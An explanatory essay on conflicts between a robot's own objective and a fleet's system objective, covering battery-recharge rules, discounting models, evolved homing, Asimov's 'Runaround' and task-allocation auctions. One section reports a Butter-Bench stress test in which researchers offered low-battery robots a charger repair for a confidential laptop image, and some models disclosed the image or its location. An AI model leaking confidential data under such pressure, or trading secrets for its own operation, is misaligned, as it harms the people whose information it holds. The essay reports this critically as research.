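# Whose objectives define "right" in multi-robot systems: what is best for one robot and what is best for the whole

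## What a robot's objective is, and four meanings of "right"

A multi-robot system is a group of robots that act in a shared space, whether or not they share an owner or a goal. Examples include a hospital's delivery robots and a city's driverless taxis. Each robot chooses its actions by its own measure, while people judge the group by other measures, such as how many deliveries arrive late. An action that does well on the robot's measure can do badly on the group's. Engineers study that gap with tools from robotics and game theory. Moral and political philosophy are also relevant, because somebody has to choose the measures, and the results often fall on people who had no part in the choice.

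A hospital delivery robot has 20% of its charge left. A nurse has just requested transport for an urgent blood sample, and this robot is the nearest to it. But the robot's program has a rule that it must recharge when its charge is at or below 25%, so it drives to the charger, and the sample waits for a more distant robot or porter.

These numbers are close to those in *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026), which simulates deliveries by replaying transport requests from the University Medical Center Freiburg. The simulation assumes that each robot has a 4 kWh battery, uses 0.025 kWh per minute of a delivery, and goes to charge after a delivery if its battery is at or below 25%. It also assumes that a specimen must arrive within 25 minutes. At 20%, the robot has enough energy for 32 minutes of work. The median trip takes about nine minutes,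 plus just under two for loading and receiving. The robot could therefore deliver the sample comfortably, whereas a full recharge takes more than an hour and a half. Under the simulation's rules, however, a robot that goes to charge leaves the pool of idle robots, so the dispatch program does not consider it for the job.

### Objectives and the people who write them

An agent is anything that senses and acts, including a robot, and its objective is the measure used to score its choices. In Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook account, a rational agent picks the action it expects to do best on its "performance measure", given what it has perceived and already knows. Desai and Riedl (2026) quote this account in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*.

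The measure of a robot's success can be simple. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, describe a robot as a hardware platform plus an algorithm, and a task as a set of goal states with a time limit. The robot succeeds if the world passes through one of the goal states in time. If the objective is "sample at the laboratory within 25 minutes", arriving after ten minutes counts the same as arriving after 24. A utility function can distinguish between the two because it assigns a number to every state of the world. When the outcome is uncertain, the robot compares expected utilities, which it calculates by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

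Someone specifies a robot's objective. Frasheri, Struhar and colleagues (2022), in *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making*, adopt an older definition on which autonomous agents realise "a set of goals or tasks for which they are designed". Machine learning makes the designer's role less direct but does not remove it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour towards those that earn reward, but a designer typically still decides what earns reward.

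*Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics* (Yang, 2023), a survey of how roboticists use utility, reviews a scheme that shows how much a designer can settle in advance. The scheme ranks a robot's "needs" in five levels, in this order: safety, basic needs such as energy and communication, capability, teaming (what the robot contributes to its group), and learning. Each level depends on the ones before it, so the robot attends to its team only after it has enough energy. In the corridor, such a robot would recharge without first comparing the battery with the blood sample. The ordering makes sense because a robot with a flat battery helps nobody. But a robot with 32 minutes of work left is far from flat, so whether it should recharge first depends on what counts as "enough" energy.

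### A constraint is not a goal

Suppose the hospital adds a second rule: never below 15%. An engineer can build this in as a constraint, which removes some actions from consideration altogether:

maximise the value of deliveries, subject to charge ≥ 15% at all times.

Or the engineer can turn it into a goal that the robot trades against other goals. *FAITH* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning under safety limits, gives the usual form of such a penalty. Applied to the battery it is:

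score = value of deliveries − β × max(0, 15 − charge),

where β is a weight that the designer picks.

The two versions can lead the same robot to opposite decisions. A median delivery, handling included, uses about 6.6% of the battery in Siwek and Świetlicka's model, so the robot would finish at about 13.4%, 1.6 points under the floor. The constraint therefore rules out the trip. Under the penalty version, if delivering an urgent sample in time is worth 10, the robot should take it when β is 1, because the penalty is only 1.6, but not when β is 10, because the penalty is 16.

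Engineers use penalties because constrained problems are generally hard to solve. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) examines how to set the penalty so that the penalized and constrained versions give the same behaviour. If the penalty is too low for that, safety and performance compete, as *FAITH* puts it, and improving one can hold back the other. Whoever sets the weight must also decide how much battery a late sample is worth. Choosing 15 over 10 in the constraint involves the same decision, though less visibly.

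In practice, hard limits and tradable goals appear together, and both can apply to the same battery. *Bi-Objective Receding-Horizon Scheduling of Nurses and Hospital Service Robots* (2026) writes battery limits as constraints: a robot cannot work while it charges, and it needs a minimum charge to start. A warehouse study, *Fleet-Level Battery-Health-Aware Scheduling for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026), keeps every robot above a reserve charge as a hard limit and also tries to reduce gradual battery wear, a goal it can trade against others.

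### Four meanings of "right"

The first thing someone might mean, in calling the robot's choice right, is that it was best by the robot's own objective. Game theorists would look for the individual optimum: the choice that scores highest on that one robot's measure, given what the other robots do. If the designer scores this robot on its battery and on the deliveries it has accepted, with nothing deducted for a sample it never accepted, then recharging is right. (When a robot should in fact recharge is a harder question than a fixed threshold suggests.)

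Someone else might use "right" to mean best by a system objective, which is a measure of how well all the robots perform together. The joint behaviour that does best on this measure is the system optimum. Suppose the hospital measures the share of urgent samples that arrive late. If nobody else can get this sample to the laboratory in time, and fetching it delays no other urgent delivery, the robot should fetch it. If a second robot can make the trip within 25 minutes, the first can recharge without making the sample late, and recharging may well help the system later.

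A robot that follows sensible local rules does not always serve the system. Siwek and Świetlicka's dispatch program gives an urgent request to a robot whenever a robot is idle, no porter is idle, and the predicted trip, lengthened to allow for busy lifts, fits the deadline. They call this rule the program's "local objective". In one set of runs, the share of urgent requests delivered late or not at all rose from 3.79% with staff alone to 4.62% with the same staff plus two robots. Staff had to load the robots, receive the goods and help with cleaning, and these chores joined the same queue as the porters' own deliveries. The support times are assumptions, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to any real hospital, but the runs do show that a series of permitted deliveries can make the service worse.

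"Right" can also mean correct, which is to say in accordance with a specification. A specification states what a robot or a group of robots must do, in a form that somebody can check behaviour against. It sorts actions into those that pass and those that fail, whereas an objective ranks them from better to worse. If the hospital's specification consists only of the 15% floor, a six-minute delivery is correct (the robot ends at about 16%), and so is driving straight to the charger. The median delivery is incorrect, however good it would be for the patient. If the specification also requires every urgent sample to arrive within 25 minutes, and this robot is the only one that can make it, then nothing the robot can do is correct, and the fault lies in the specification.

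The fourth meaning is morally right. Frasheri and colleagues describe ethics as concepts and principles that guide people in questions of "what is right or wrong, good and evil". In the corridor, the moral answer depends on facts that the other three measures may leave out, above all what happens to the patient if the sample is late. In the Freiburg simulation, specimens make up 84% of all requests and every one counts as urgent, whether it is for a routine check or for a patient who is bleeding heavily. Most people would want the robot to go for the bleeding patient, and would not much care that it finished at 13%. For a routine sample, they might prefer to keep the robot in reserve. Whether correct behaviour is ever morally right simply because it is correct is a separate dispute.

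For a median trip that only this robot can make in time, its own objective favours recharging, the system objective favours the delivery, the specification forbids the delivery, and the moral answer depends on the patient. If a second charged robot is in the next corridor, recharging will usually be right in all four senses. That is probably why the differences are easy to overlook when a fleet has spare robots.

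### Who owns the robots, and whom they serve

The conflict also changes with the kind of multi-robot system. When one owner runs all the robots for one purpose, as in the hospital, a clash between a robot's objective and the system's is a design problem, because the owner can rewrite either. In principle, the owner could even treat the fleet as one large agent, as Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019) point out in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*. This is difficult because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of robots. Ten robots with five options each have nearly ten million combinations.

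Rewriting robots' programs is harder when several owners share a space. In a hospital, for example, a contractor's cleaning robots and a supplier's pharmacy robots might wait for the same lift. Frasheri and colleagues, whose example is self-driving cars, assume that agents from different organisations may have conflicting goals and may even lie when it benefits them. No single owner can change every robot's program, and there may be no agreed system objective to guide the changes.

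Another difficulty is that robots serving individual users work for people who want different things. Rădulescu and colleagues give the example of two commuters going to the same place. A taxi takes 10 minutes and costs 20, or 10 each if they share it, and the train takes 30 minutes and costs 5. Even if both commuters' software works correctly, a thrifty commuter's program will choose the train, and a companion in a hurry will then pay 20 for the taxi instead of 10.

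Yang's survey takes over from Rădulescu and colleagues a division of utility into three types that helps to keep these cases apart:

- Team utility: all the agents serve one interest, such as that of a single company. They look for the joint plan π that maximises u(V^π), where V^π lists the expected results of the plan on each objective and u turns the list into one number.
- Individual utility: each agent i has its own function u_i and tries to maximise u_i(V^π), although it controls only its own part of the plan. Even when every agent gets the same results, they may value them differently.
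- Social-choice utility: a further function weighs the individual utilities, and sometimes the results themselves, into a measure of overall welfare. In traffic it might count pollution as well as how fairly the waiting at lights falls on different vehicles.

The two accounts of the last type differ slightly in who is said to care about overall welfare. Yang writes that the agents do. Rădulescu and colleagues write that "we" do, meaning the people who design the algorithm or an outside observer who wants a fair outcome. Their wording, which came first, is more exact, because a welfare function enters a system only when a person puts it there. Ownership doesn't determine the type of utility. The hospital has one owner and presumably one purpose, yet the robot's designer gave it a rule based only on its own battery.

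### The people around the robot

Several people and organizations influence what happens in the corridor or are affected by it. The designer wrote the 25% rule. The owner, perhaps the hospital or a leasing firm, pays for the battery. The operator runs the fleet daily and may be able to change the threshold. The nurse who requested the transport and the technician waiting for the sample are users. Bystanders, such as a visitor in the robot's path or a porter who wants the same lift, never asked the robot for anything. The patient whose blood is in the tube has more at stake than any of them and may not know that the robot exists. A public authority, such as a health regulator or a fire service, can set rules that everyone in the building must follow.

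Some of these people are principals, meaning persons or bodies on whose behalf the robot acts. The term comes from the law of agency. Under the definition Desai and Riedl quote, a principal agrees that an agent shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Everyone else the agent deals with is a third party. The textbook definition of a rational agent includes a performance measure but no principal, and Desai and Riedl find that computer science lacks an equivalent of the legal duties to be loyal and to avoid conflicts of interest. They do not conclude that software should count as a legal agent. But the gap matters in practice at the hospital, where the owner who wants the battery to last and the nurse who wants the sample moved both have some claim to be the robot's principal.

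People who watch the robot roll past the sample may call it selfish. Researchers use a similar term, "self-interested", but mean only that each agent maximises its own function. A selfish person has interests and puts them ahead of other people's. Goodrich and colleagues' simplest example of an autonomous device is a thermostat, which turns the air conditioner on if the room is at or above the set temperature and off otherwise. Nobody calls a thermostat selfish. The delivery robot's program is longer, but its battery rule is of the same kind, and it protects the interest of the owner, who wants the robot to work again tomorrow. If the rule makes a sample late, the nurse's complaint is against whoever set the threshold at 25%.

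## What is best for one robot: the case of the battery

The simplest way to make a robot protect its battery is a fixed threshold, like the hospital's 25% rule. A robot can also calculate that it should recharge, because with a flat battery it can't do any more of the work its objective rewards. Or it can acquire the habit through artificial evolution or learning, without anyone writing a rule about batteries. These three robots would look the same driving to their chargers, but they would respond differently to an urgent job.

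### Thresholds and other simple rules

*Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour* (Wawerla and Vaughan, 2008) describes the fixed threshold as a standard approach in research and commercial robots. Some robots apply the threshold to the battery's charge, while others apply it to the time since the last charge, which is easier to program but less accurate.

A fixed threshold is simple, but in an earlier study of a surveying task, the same two researchers found that an adaptive threshold got more work done. A method borrowed from biology, which maximises the rate of energy intake, beat both by a large margin. One weakness of a fixed threshold is that a robot beside the charger turns back at the same battery level as a robot at the far end of the building, so the programmer has to set that level high enough for the robot with the longest trip.

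Animals also have to divide their time between feeding and other activities, and some early work on robot batteries came from the study of animal behaviour. McFarland and Spier (1997), in *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots*, studied robots that alternate between work and refuelling. As Wawerla and Vaughan summarise it, their rule uses two quantities: the deficit, or how short the robot is of a resource, and the cue, or how strongly the robot senses that the resource is available. A robot with a nearly full battery passes a charger by, while one with a half-empty battery may stop if a charger is close. The rule can keep a robot supplied with two resources without any planning. Wawerla and Vaughan object that it ignores what a robot loses by switching between activities. They also doubt that a rule with no foresight could handle work that loses value with time.

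"Self-sufficient" is easily confused with "autonomous". Wawerla (2010), in *Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots*, calls an agent self-sufficient if it meets all its essential needs over a long period in a given environment. He quotes McFarland's view that an outsider cannot learn enough about an autonomous agent to control it. NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers get their energy from sunlight but move only when mission control tells them to, so they are self-sufficient without being very autonomous. Similarly, the hospital robot charges itself, but anyone who knows the 25% rule can predict when. Wawerla adds that a highly autonomous robot must also be self-sufficient, because whoever refuels a robot has some control over it.

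### Calculating when to recharge

Wawerla and Vaughan (2008) derive the decision to recharge from the value of the work. At any moment, their robot is charging, travelling to a work site, working or travelling back to the charger. Only work earns a reward. If the battery runs out anywhere except at the charger, the robot stops for good and earns nothing more.

The model also discounts work over time, so each second of work is worth β times as much as the second before, where β is between 0 and 1. Work loses half its value in about 38 minutes at β = 0.9997 and in 69 seconds at β = 0.99. β represents how urgently the owner wants the work done. Wawerla and Vaughan point out that people might wait a day or two for geological observations from Mars, but not for the rescue of trapped miners.

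The robot has only two sensible points at which to stop working. It can stop when it has exactly enough energy for the trip back, or it can spend that energy on work too and never return. Leaving any earlier would delay work that is worth more now than later. In the office that Wawerla and Vaughan simulated, the trip took about 85 seconds and used less than 2% of the battery, so a robot that headed back at 25% charge would have arrived with most of that charge unused.

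To compare the two options, let R0 be the reward from the first work period and T the length of a full cycle of working, travelling back, charging and travelling out again. The second work period starts T seconds after the first, so it is worth β^T × R0. The third is worth β^(2T) × R0, and so on. A robot that recharges forever therefore earns

R0 + β^T R0 + β^(2T) R0 + … = R0 / (1 − β^T).

A robot that works until its battery is flat earns R0 + R+, where R+ is the reward for work done with the energy it would have used to return. A rational robot compares this total with the total for returning and chooses the larger. It needs to compare them only once, because this kind of discounting reduces all future rewards by the same proportion. If returning is best after the first work period, it is best after every later one.

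Suppose a robot charges for six minutes, travels for two minutes each way and works for ten. A full cycle then takes 1,200 seconds. Suppose also that driving uses half as much power as working, so that the energy for the return trip would pay for 60 more seconds of work. If we leave out the factors that both options share, R0 is 1 − β^600 and R+ is β^600 − β^660. The totals to compare are:

returning: (1 − β^600) / (1 − β^1200)

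running flat: 1 − β^660

| β | Time for work to lose half its value | Returning to charge | Running flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9997 | about 38 minutes | 0.545 | 0.180 |
| 0.99 | about 69 seconds | 0.9976 | 0.9987 |

At β = 0.9997, the first work period contributes 0.165 whether the robot then goes home or keeps working. Working an extra minute, until the battery is flat, adds only 0.015, while all the later work periods together add 0.380, so the robot should go home. At β = 0.99, the first period contributes 0.9976. The extra minute adds 0.0011 and all the later periods together add about 0.000006, so the robot should keep working until the battery is flat.

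For these figures, the answer changes at a β of about 0.9972, where work loses half its value in roughly four minutes. Wawerla and Vaughan calculated a switching point of 0.9979 for their simulated office, a half-life of about five and a half minutes, and their simulation runs closely matched this value.

Both rows of the table have the same robot, battery and distance to the charger. Only the owner's urgency differs, and it determines whether protecting the battery is rational. Wawerla and Vaughan suggest that an owner could tune a robot's behaviour by adjusting β. They also state that a rational robot and its owner care about the reward from the work and are indifferent to how long the robot lasts, which they consider a key difference between robots and animals.

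### What the owner would add to the model

An owner should be wary of the second row, because the advantage of running flat is so small. The extra minute of work comes after ten minutes of earlier work, when a second of work is worth about 0.24% of its starting value. The whole minute is therefore worth about a tenth of a second of work at the start, and few owners would strand a robot for that. Running flat still comes out ahead in the model because the only loss counted is the robot's later work, on which a very urgent owner places almost no value. If the owner also had to pay for a new robot, even a low price would reverse the result. Running flat would look better, however, if a porter could carry the robot back to its charger.

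Wawerla and Vaughan acknowledge that adding up rewards forever slightly favours returning to recharge, since no robot lasts forever. This makes little difference to the first row of the table. A risk of breaking down acts as a further discount on later cycles, and at β = 0.9997 running flat would be the better choice only if the robot had less than about a 12% chance of surviving from each work period to the next.

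The model can also be used to calculate how long a robot should charge. Time spent charging delays the work, so a full charge is not always best, although it is commonly assumed to be. For the simulated office, with β at 0.9997, the predicted best charging time was 1,219 seconds, and the best time in simulation was 1,170 seconds. A full charge at the same rate would take 5,040 seconds, so the robot does best if it leaves with its battery about a quarter full. For a job done only once, the best time rises to 2,873 seconds, because a longer charge no longer delays a series of later work periods.

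These results depend on conditions that a hospital may not meet. The model assumes that the battery charges at a constant rate, though real batteries often don't, and that the robot knows how much energy the trip home will take. Even in the simulation, travel times varied by up to six seconds, and the robot needed a small reserve to avoid stopping on the way. A robot that may have to wait for a lift, or for another robot to leave the charger, needs a larger reserve. The hospital's 25% may be reasonable, but somebody would have to justify it based on the delays in that building.

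### Robots that evolved to recharge

Artificial evolution can produce the same behaviour without a threshold or an equation. In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada put a wheeled robot 55 mm across in a 40 by 45 cm walled arena. A black patch in one corner served as the charger, and a tower of small lamps stood over it. A computer simulated the battery, which lasted 50 steps, or about 20 seconds, and refilled instantly when the robot crossed the patch. A small neural network controlled the wheels, using input from distance and light sensors, a floor sensor and a battery gauge.

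The researchers began with random networks and tested each of them on the robot. They then copied the networks with the best scores, recombined and slightly altered the copies, and tested again. The score at each step was

V × (1 − i),

where V measures the speed of the wheels and i is the reading of the most active distance sensor, which is high near a wall. A robot therefore scored well by moving fast in open space. The formula did not include the charger, and the robot earned nothing while it was on the black patch.

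After 240 generations, which took ten days, the best robot roamed the arena and returned to the patch with about 10% of its charge left, roughly five steps before it would have stopped. When the researchers started it with a full battery, it avoided the patch, but with 12% left, it drove straight there. Floreano and Keller (2010) later used the experiment in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* as an example of how complex behaviour can evolve through selection and random mutation.

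Nobody told the robot to recharge, but the scoring rewarded recharging. The researchers added up the score over a robot's whole life and divided it by 150, the maximum number of steps. A robot that never recharged could move for only 50 steps, so it could earn at most a third of the highest possible score. Recharging evolved by trial and error because a robot with a flat battery earns nothing, which is the same reason Wawerla and Vaughan built into their model. Floreano and Mondada write that the agent itself created the sub-goal of timely homing. This slightly overstates the robot's role, since they had supplied the charger, the battery gauge and a score that stopped growing when the battery ran out.

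The method also had limits. The evolved robot missed the charger from a few starting positions. When the researchers put obstacles in the arena from the beginning, the robot didn't learn to recharge regularly. When they added the obstacles later, the best robots reached the charger from very few positions after almost 1,000 hours of evolution. The battery was also simulated. The researchers estimated that a real one, which took half an hour to recharge, would have extended their ten-day experiment to about six years.

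Evolution does not always favour a long life. Haasdijk (2015), in *Combining Conflicting Environmental and Task Requirements in Evolutionary Robotics*, accepts that robots can evolve to visit charging stations without an explicit goal, because the robots that visit them get more chances to pass on their programs. He then tested what happens when survival and work conflict. Each of his 100 simulated robots lived for about 2,000 time steps and transmitted its program to any inactive robots it passed. The inactive robots later restarted with an altered copy of one of the programs they had received. The simulation had no batteries, but the robots could collect small pucks, each of which removed a fixed share of the robot's remaining life.

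The population evolved to avoid the harmful pucks when the inactive robots chose at random among the programs they had received, but went on collecting them when the robots favoured programs whose owners had collected more pucks. For penalties of up to 20% of remaining life, the robots collected about as many pucks per step of active life as they did when the pucks were harmless. The rate fell appreciably only when each puck took away half of the remaining life. This surprised Haasdijk, because robots with shorter lives have less time to spread their programs. The choice between a long life and a productive one depended on how he had set up the selection, much as it depends on the owner's β in the recharging model.

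### A robot that goes round in circles

Isaac Asimov's 1942 short story "Runaround" describes a robot that protects itself for a different reason. Two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to repair the equipment that shields their station from the sun. Speedy follows three laws: it must not injure people or let them come to harm, it must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. There is danger near the selenium pool, and the engineers find Speedy circling it instead of fetching the selenium or coming back.

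If the laws were a strict ranking, Speedy would obey the order and take the risk. In the story, however, each law has a strength that varies with the situation. One of the engineers had given the order casually, without explaining that their lives depended on it. The manufacturer had also made Speedy's self-protection unusually strong, because the robot was so expensive. A simple formula shows how this leads to a circle. Let the order pull the robot towards the pool with a constant strength a, and let the danger push it away with strength b/r, where r is its distance from the pool. The robot moves in while a is greater than b/r and backs off when it is smaller, so it settles at

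r = b/a.

A more urgent order shrinks the circle, and a stronger drive for self-protection widens it.

Wawerla and Vaughan's robot would not behave like this, because it compares complete plans, and a plan to circle forever uses energy without earning any reward. Speedy responds only to the balance of forces at its current position. Circling could still be optimal for a robot with a different objective. If a designer rewarded closeness to the selenium, as a rough substitute for delivering it, and penalized danger, then staying at a middle distance could earn the highest score and be the robot's individual optimum, even though the engineers would still have no selenium.

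The story also shows that a robot may not learn how urgent a task is to its owner. The engineers need the selenium at once, but their casual order conveys almost none of that urgency to Speedy. In terms of the recharging model, they set β too close to 1. One of them breaks the deadlock by walking into danger where Speedy can see him, which triggers the first law. The engineers then send Speedy to another pool with a much more forceful order, and it returns with the selenium.

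### Language models on a low battery

Some recent robots use a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, to choose their actions. The model may never have learned to manage a battery, but its training text includes many stories about people and robots in danger. Researchers have to test how it responds to a low battery, because this is hard to predict from the way it was built.

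Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) ran such tests in *Butter-Bench* at Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems in real settings. They connected language models to a small wheeled robot with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray. At each step the model received images, a map and messages, and chose one action, such as driving to a point, waiting, sending a message or docking at the charger. Its general instructions included putting itself in the best position to help in the future when it had nothing left to do, which gave it a reason to keep its battery charged.

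The main job was to deliver butter in an office. The researchers tested the whole errand, with a limit of 15 minutes, and five parts of it separately:

- finding packages near the exit
- working out which package contained the butter
- noticing that the user had left their desk
- waiting until the user confirmed that they had taken the butter
- planning a long route in stages of at most four metres

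Each model attempted each task five times. Three people also did the tasks by remote control, using the same actions.

| Controller | All six tasks | Whole errand | Waiting for confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95% | 100% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% | 40% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| Gemini ER 1.5 | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 | 23% | 40% | 0% |
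| Llama 4 Maverick | 7% | 0% | 0% |

The gap between people and models is wide, but the ranking of the models is uncertain. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 12 of 30 attempts and Claude Opus 4.1 in 11. Sharrock and colleagues list the small number of trials and the single test environment among the study's limitations.

In the waiting task, the user asked the robot to deliver the butter and then go back to charge. Grok 4 announced the delivery and docked six seconds later, before anyone could have taken the butter from the tray. Its mistake was not waiting, and even the human operators failed this task a third of the time. This type of failure could be mistaken for self-protection, but the user had told the robot to return to the charger, and the researchers started every trial with enough battery.

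The scores are also an outdated measure of what such robots can do. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a successor to the Gemini ER 1.5 model in the table, and claimed that it had better spatial reasoning. In July, Hansen and Xu (2026) announced Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google promotes for organising tasks and for collaboration between robots. Nobody seems to have published Butter-Bench results for either model or repeated the low-battery test with them.

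That test grew out of an accident. During early development, the robot's battery was down to 19% and its charging dock malfunctioned. The program kept instructing Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older model, to dock. After many failed attempts the model was producing pages of mock error messages, an imaginary therapy session and a musical about docking. This makes entertaining reading, but it is weak evidence of anything like fear. A language model continues the text in front of it, and this text consisted of the same failure over and over again. Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce the episode with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt but did nothing as dramatic. (Whether any robot has interests that count morally is a separate question.)

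The researchers then deliberately created a similar situation. They let the battery run low, led the model to believe that its charger was broken, and offered to fix the charger if the model did something it should not do. Wawerla had this kind of control in mind when he wrote that a robot that depends on others for energy is less autonomous. In one case, the researchers wanted a picture of an open laptop showing a confidential document about layoffs. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture. GPT-5 declined to share what was on the screen but revealed where the laptop was.

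Sharrock and colleagues interpret the two results as security weaknesses that arise from differences in how well the models understand images, not as robots giving up secrets to save themselves. They suggest that Claude may not have understood that the document was confidential. GPT-5's answer also has an innocent explanation. In the conversation reproduced in the paper, the user offers to come and close the laptop and asks where the robot is, and a helpful assistant might well answer even if its battery were full.

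The paper reports no trials in which the researchers made the same requests of a robot with a full battery and a working charger, so the effect of the low battery is unknown. To measure it, they would need to vary the battery charge and the offer of a repair separately, make many more attempts, and use a document that the model could clearly read. If a model gave up the document only when its battery was low and it was offered a repair, that would be evidence that it was trading the secret for power.

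## What is best for the system, and why there is more than one answer

A fleet operator needs a system objective to judge how the way a robot manages its battery affects the group, whether that behaviour comes from a rule, a calculation or evolution. The instruction "do what is best for the system" is not enough, because a program needs a number by which to compare plans. A fleet produces many numbers, such as metres driven, minutes waited, energy used and samples delivered, and the plan that does best on one may do badly on another.

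Gerkey and Matarić (2004), in *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, begin their analysis with this choice. Task allocation is the problem of deciding which robot should do which task, and they point out that a designer who wants the best allocation must first decide what to optimise. Ideally it would be the performance of the whole system. But that is often hard to measure while the robots are working, and people rarely know in advance how each possible allocation would affect it. Designers therefore use an estimate. In Gerkey and Matarić's version, each robot predicts the quality Q of the work it would do and the cost C in resources such as power, and the utility of giving it the task is

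U = Q − C,

or zero if the robot can't do the task or the cost is at least as high as the quality. A robot with a quality of 20 and a cost of 10 therefore ties with one that has a quality of 15 and a cost of 5. If the task is to map a building, the first robot would make a better map and the second would save power. The formula treats the two as equally good because somebody has already decided how much map quality a unit of power is worth.

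### Three common team objectives

When robots work together for one owner, roboticists usually call the system objective a team objective. Three are common:

- Least total cost: add up what all the robots spend, in distance or energy, and make the sum as small as possible.
- Least cost for the busiest robot: make the largest amount that any one robot spends as small as possible. If the robots start together and travel at the same speed, this plan also finishes the whole job soonest.
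- Least average waiting time: make the average time between a request and a robot's arrival as short as possible.

If c_i is the cost to robot i, t_j is how long task j waits, and n is the number of tasks, the quantities to minimise are the total cost, Σ c_i, the highest cost to any one robot, max c_i, and the average wait, (1/n) Σ t_j. A designer can also add weights, so that an hour's delay counts for more on an important task than on a trivial one.

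### Two robots on a corridor

A small example shows how these objectives can lead to different plans. Robot A stands at the 0 m mark of a corridor with 8 units of charge. Robot B stands at 11 m with 20 units. One person needs a robot at 4 m and another needs one at 6 m. Driving a metre takes one second and one unit of charge. For simplicity, the tasks take no time or energy, and the robots don't have to drive back afterwards.

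Suppose the fleet's manager also considers a fourth objective, which is to keep the lowest charge in the fleet as high as possible so that no robot drops out. There are four ways to share the tasks:

| Plan | Total cost | Cost for the busiest robot | Average wait (seconds) | Lowest remaining charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A does both | 6 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| A goes to 4 m, B to 6 m | 9 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
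| B does both | 7 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| A goes to 6 m, B to 4 m | 13 | 7 | 6.5 | 2 |

Minimizing the total charge used gives both tasks to A. This suits whoever pays for the electricity, but it leaves A with 2 units of charge, too little to return to where it started. Minimizing the charge used by the busiest robot splits the tasks, and so does minimizing the average waiting time. The split suits the people who are waiting, since each gets the robot that can arrive soonest. Giving one person's wait more weight than the other's would not change this result, because neither has to wait longer for the other to be served sooner. The split uses three more units of charge than giving both tasks to A.

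If the goal is to keep the lowest charge high, B gets both tasks and finishes with 13 units, while A keeps all 8 of its units. This suits people who haven't asked for anything yet, but the person at 4 m waits seven seconds instead of four.

The split beats the last plan, in which the robots drive past each other's tasks, on all four measures. So even when a fleet has several defensible optima, some plans are still bad. To choose among the optima, somebody has to decide how much to give up on one measure to gain on another. The split finishes one second sooner than giving A both tasks but uses three more units of charge, so it is the better choice if a second is worth more than three units. If the time and the electricity matter to different people, they may disagree about that trade-off, and theorems limit how well any procedure can combine their preferences.

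Many fleets allocate tasks by auction, where the formula for a bid implicitly sets the objective. *The Power of Sequential Single-Item Auctions for Agent Coordination* (Koenig, Tovey and colleagues, 2006) describes an auction in which every robot bids on every open task, the lowest bid wins one task, and the robots then bid again on the rest. Each robot bids the distance that a task would add to its route. In the corridor example, A wins the task at 4 m with a bid of 4. Its route now reaches 4 m, so it bids only 2 for the task at 6 m and beats B's bid of 5. The resulting plan has the shortest total distance.

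If each robot instead bids the length of its whole route, A still wins the task at 4 m, but it must bid 6 m for the other task, and B wins that one with 5 m. The robots now split the tasks because a programmer changed one line of code. *Auction-Based Multi-Robot Routing* (Lagoudakis, Markakis and colleagues, 2005) analysed various bidding rules for different team objectives, and *The Generation of Bidding Rules for Auction-Based Robot Coordination* (Tovey, Lagoudakis and colleagues, 2005) proposed a systematic way to derive the rule from the objective.

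How close an auction is guaranteed to come to the best result also depends on the objective. With the extra-distance rule, when the robots know the whole space, the total distance is at most twice the shortest possible. Koenig and colleagues report that no such fixed limit exists for the other team objectives they studied.

### What fleet software optimises

Open-RMF is open-source software for coordinating several fleets of robots in one building. When a request comes in, a dispatcher program invites bids, and the software for each fleet replies with a cost. In answer to a question from Odin-byte (2024), in *Task Cost Estimation*, the developer mxgrey gave the formula for the cost of a task:

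cost = F − I,

where F is the time at which the task should finish and I is the earliest time at which it may start. If a delivery may start at 10:00 and should finish at 10:12, it costs 12 minutes. This is a measure of lateness, although the 12 minutes include the time that the work itself takes.

Another developer, Yadunund, explains in the thread *How to use recharge_threshold?* that the software adds a new task to all the tasks in the queues of a fleet's robots, then looks for the assignment that finishes them all in the shortest time relative to their requested starts. Open-RMF's objective is therefore close to minimizing average waiting time. If both people on the corridor want a robot immediately, the total lateness is 10 seconds when A does both tasks, 9 when the robots split them and 12 when B does both, so the software should choose the split.

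The planner treats the battery as a constraint. According to mxgrey, a robot's charge must not fall below a threshold before the task is finished. In a reply to RDaneelOlivav (2022), in *How doe sthe automatic go to battery task work?*, Yadunund describes how the planner applies this threshold. The planner estimates the robot's charge after each task. If the estimate is below the threshold, the planner adds a recharge before the task, or drops the task from that robot's sequence if the robot couldn't do it even after recharging.

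Changing the threshold by one unit can therefore change the plan, even though the objective stays the same. With a threshold of 4 units, robot A is allowed to drive to 4 m, because it arrives with exactly 4, and the robots split the tasks, which suits the people waiting now. With a threshold of 5, A would have to recharge before either task. Unless it could do so within a few seconds, B would do both, which keeps a reserve.

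There is a further choice when several fleets bid. The operator can configure how the dispatcher compares the bids, and dlfksj, in *Task allocation method*, lists three methods in the code. Going by their names, they pick the fleet whose cost rises least, the fleet with the lowest cost, or the fleet that finishes soonest. Suppose a request arrives at 10:00. A busy fleet's total lateness would rise from 60 minutes to 80, and it would finish the new task at 10:20. A quiet fleet's would rise from 10 minutes to 40, and it would finish at 10:30. The busy fleet wins if the dispatcher looks at the increase or the finishing time, while the quiet fleet wins if it looks at the total. (Fleets with different owners may also disagree about whether the rule gives each of them fair access to the building.)

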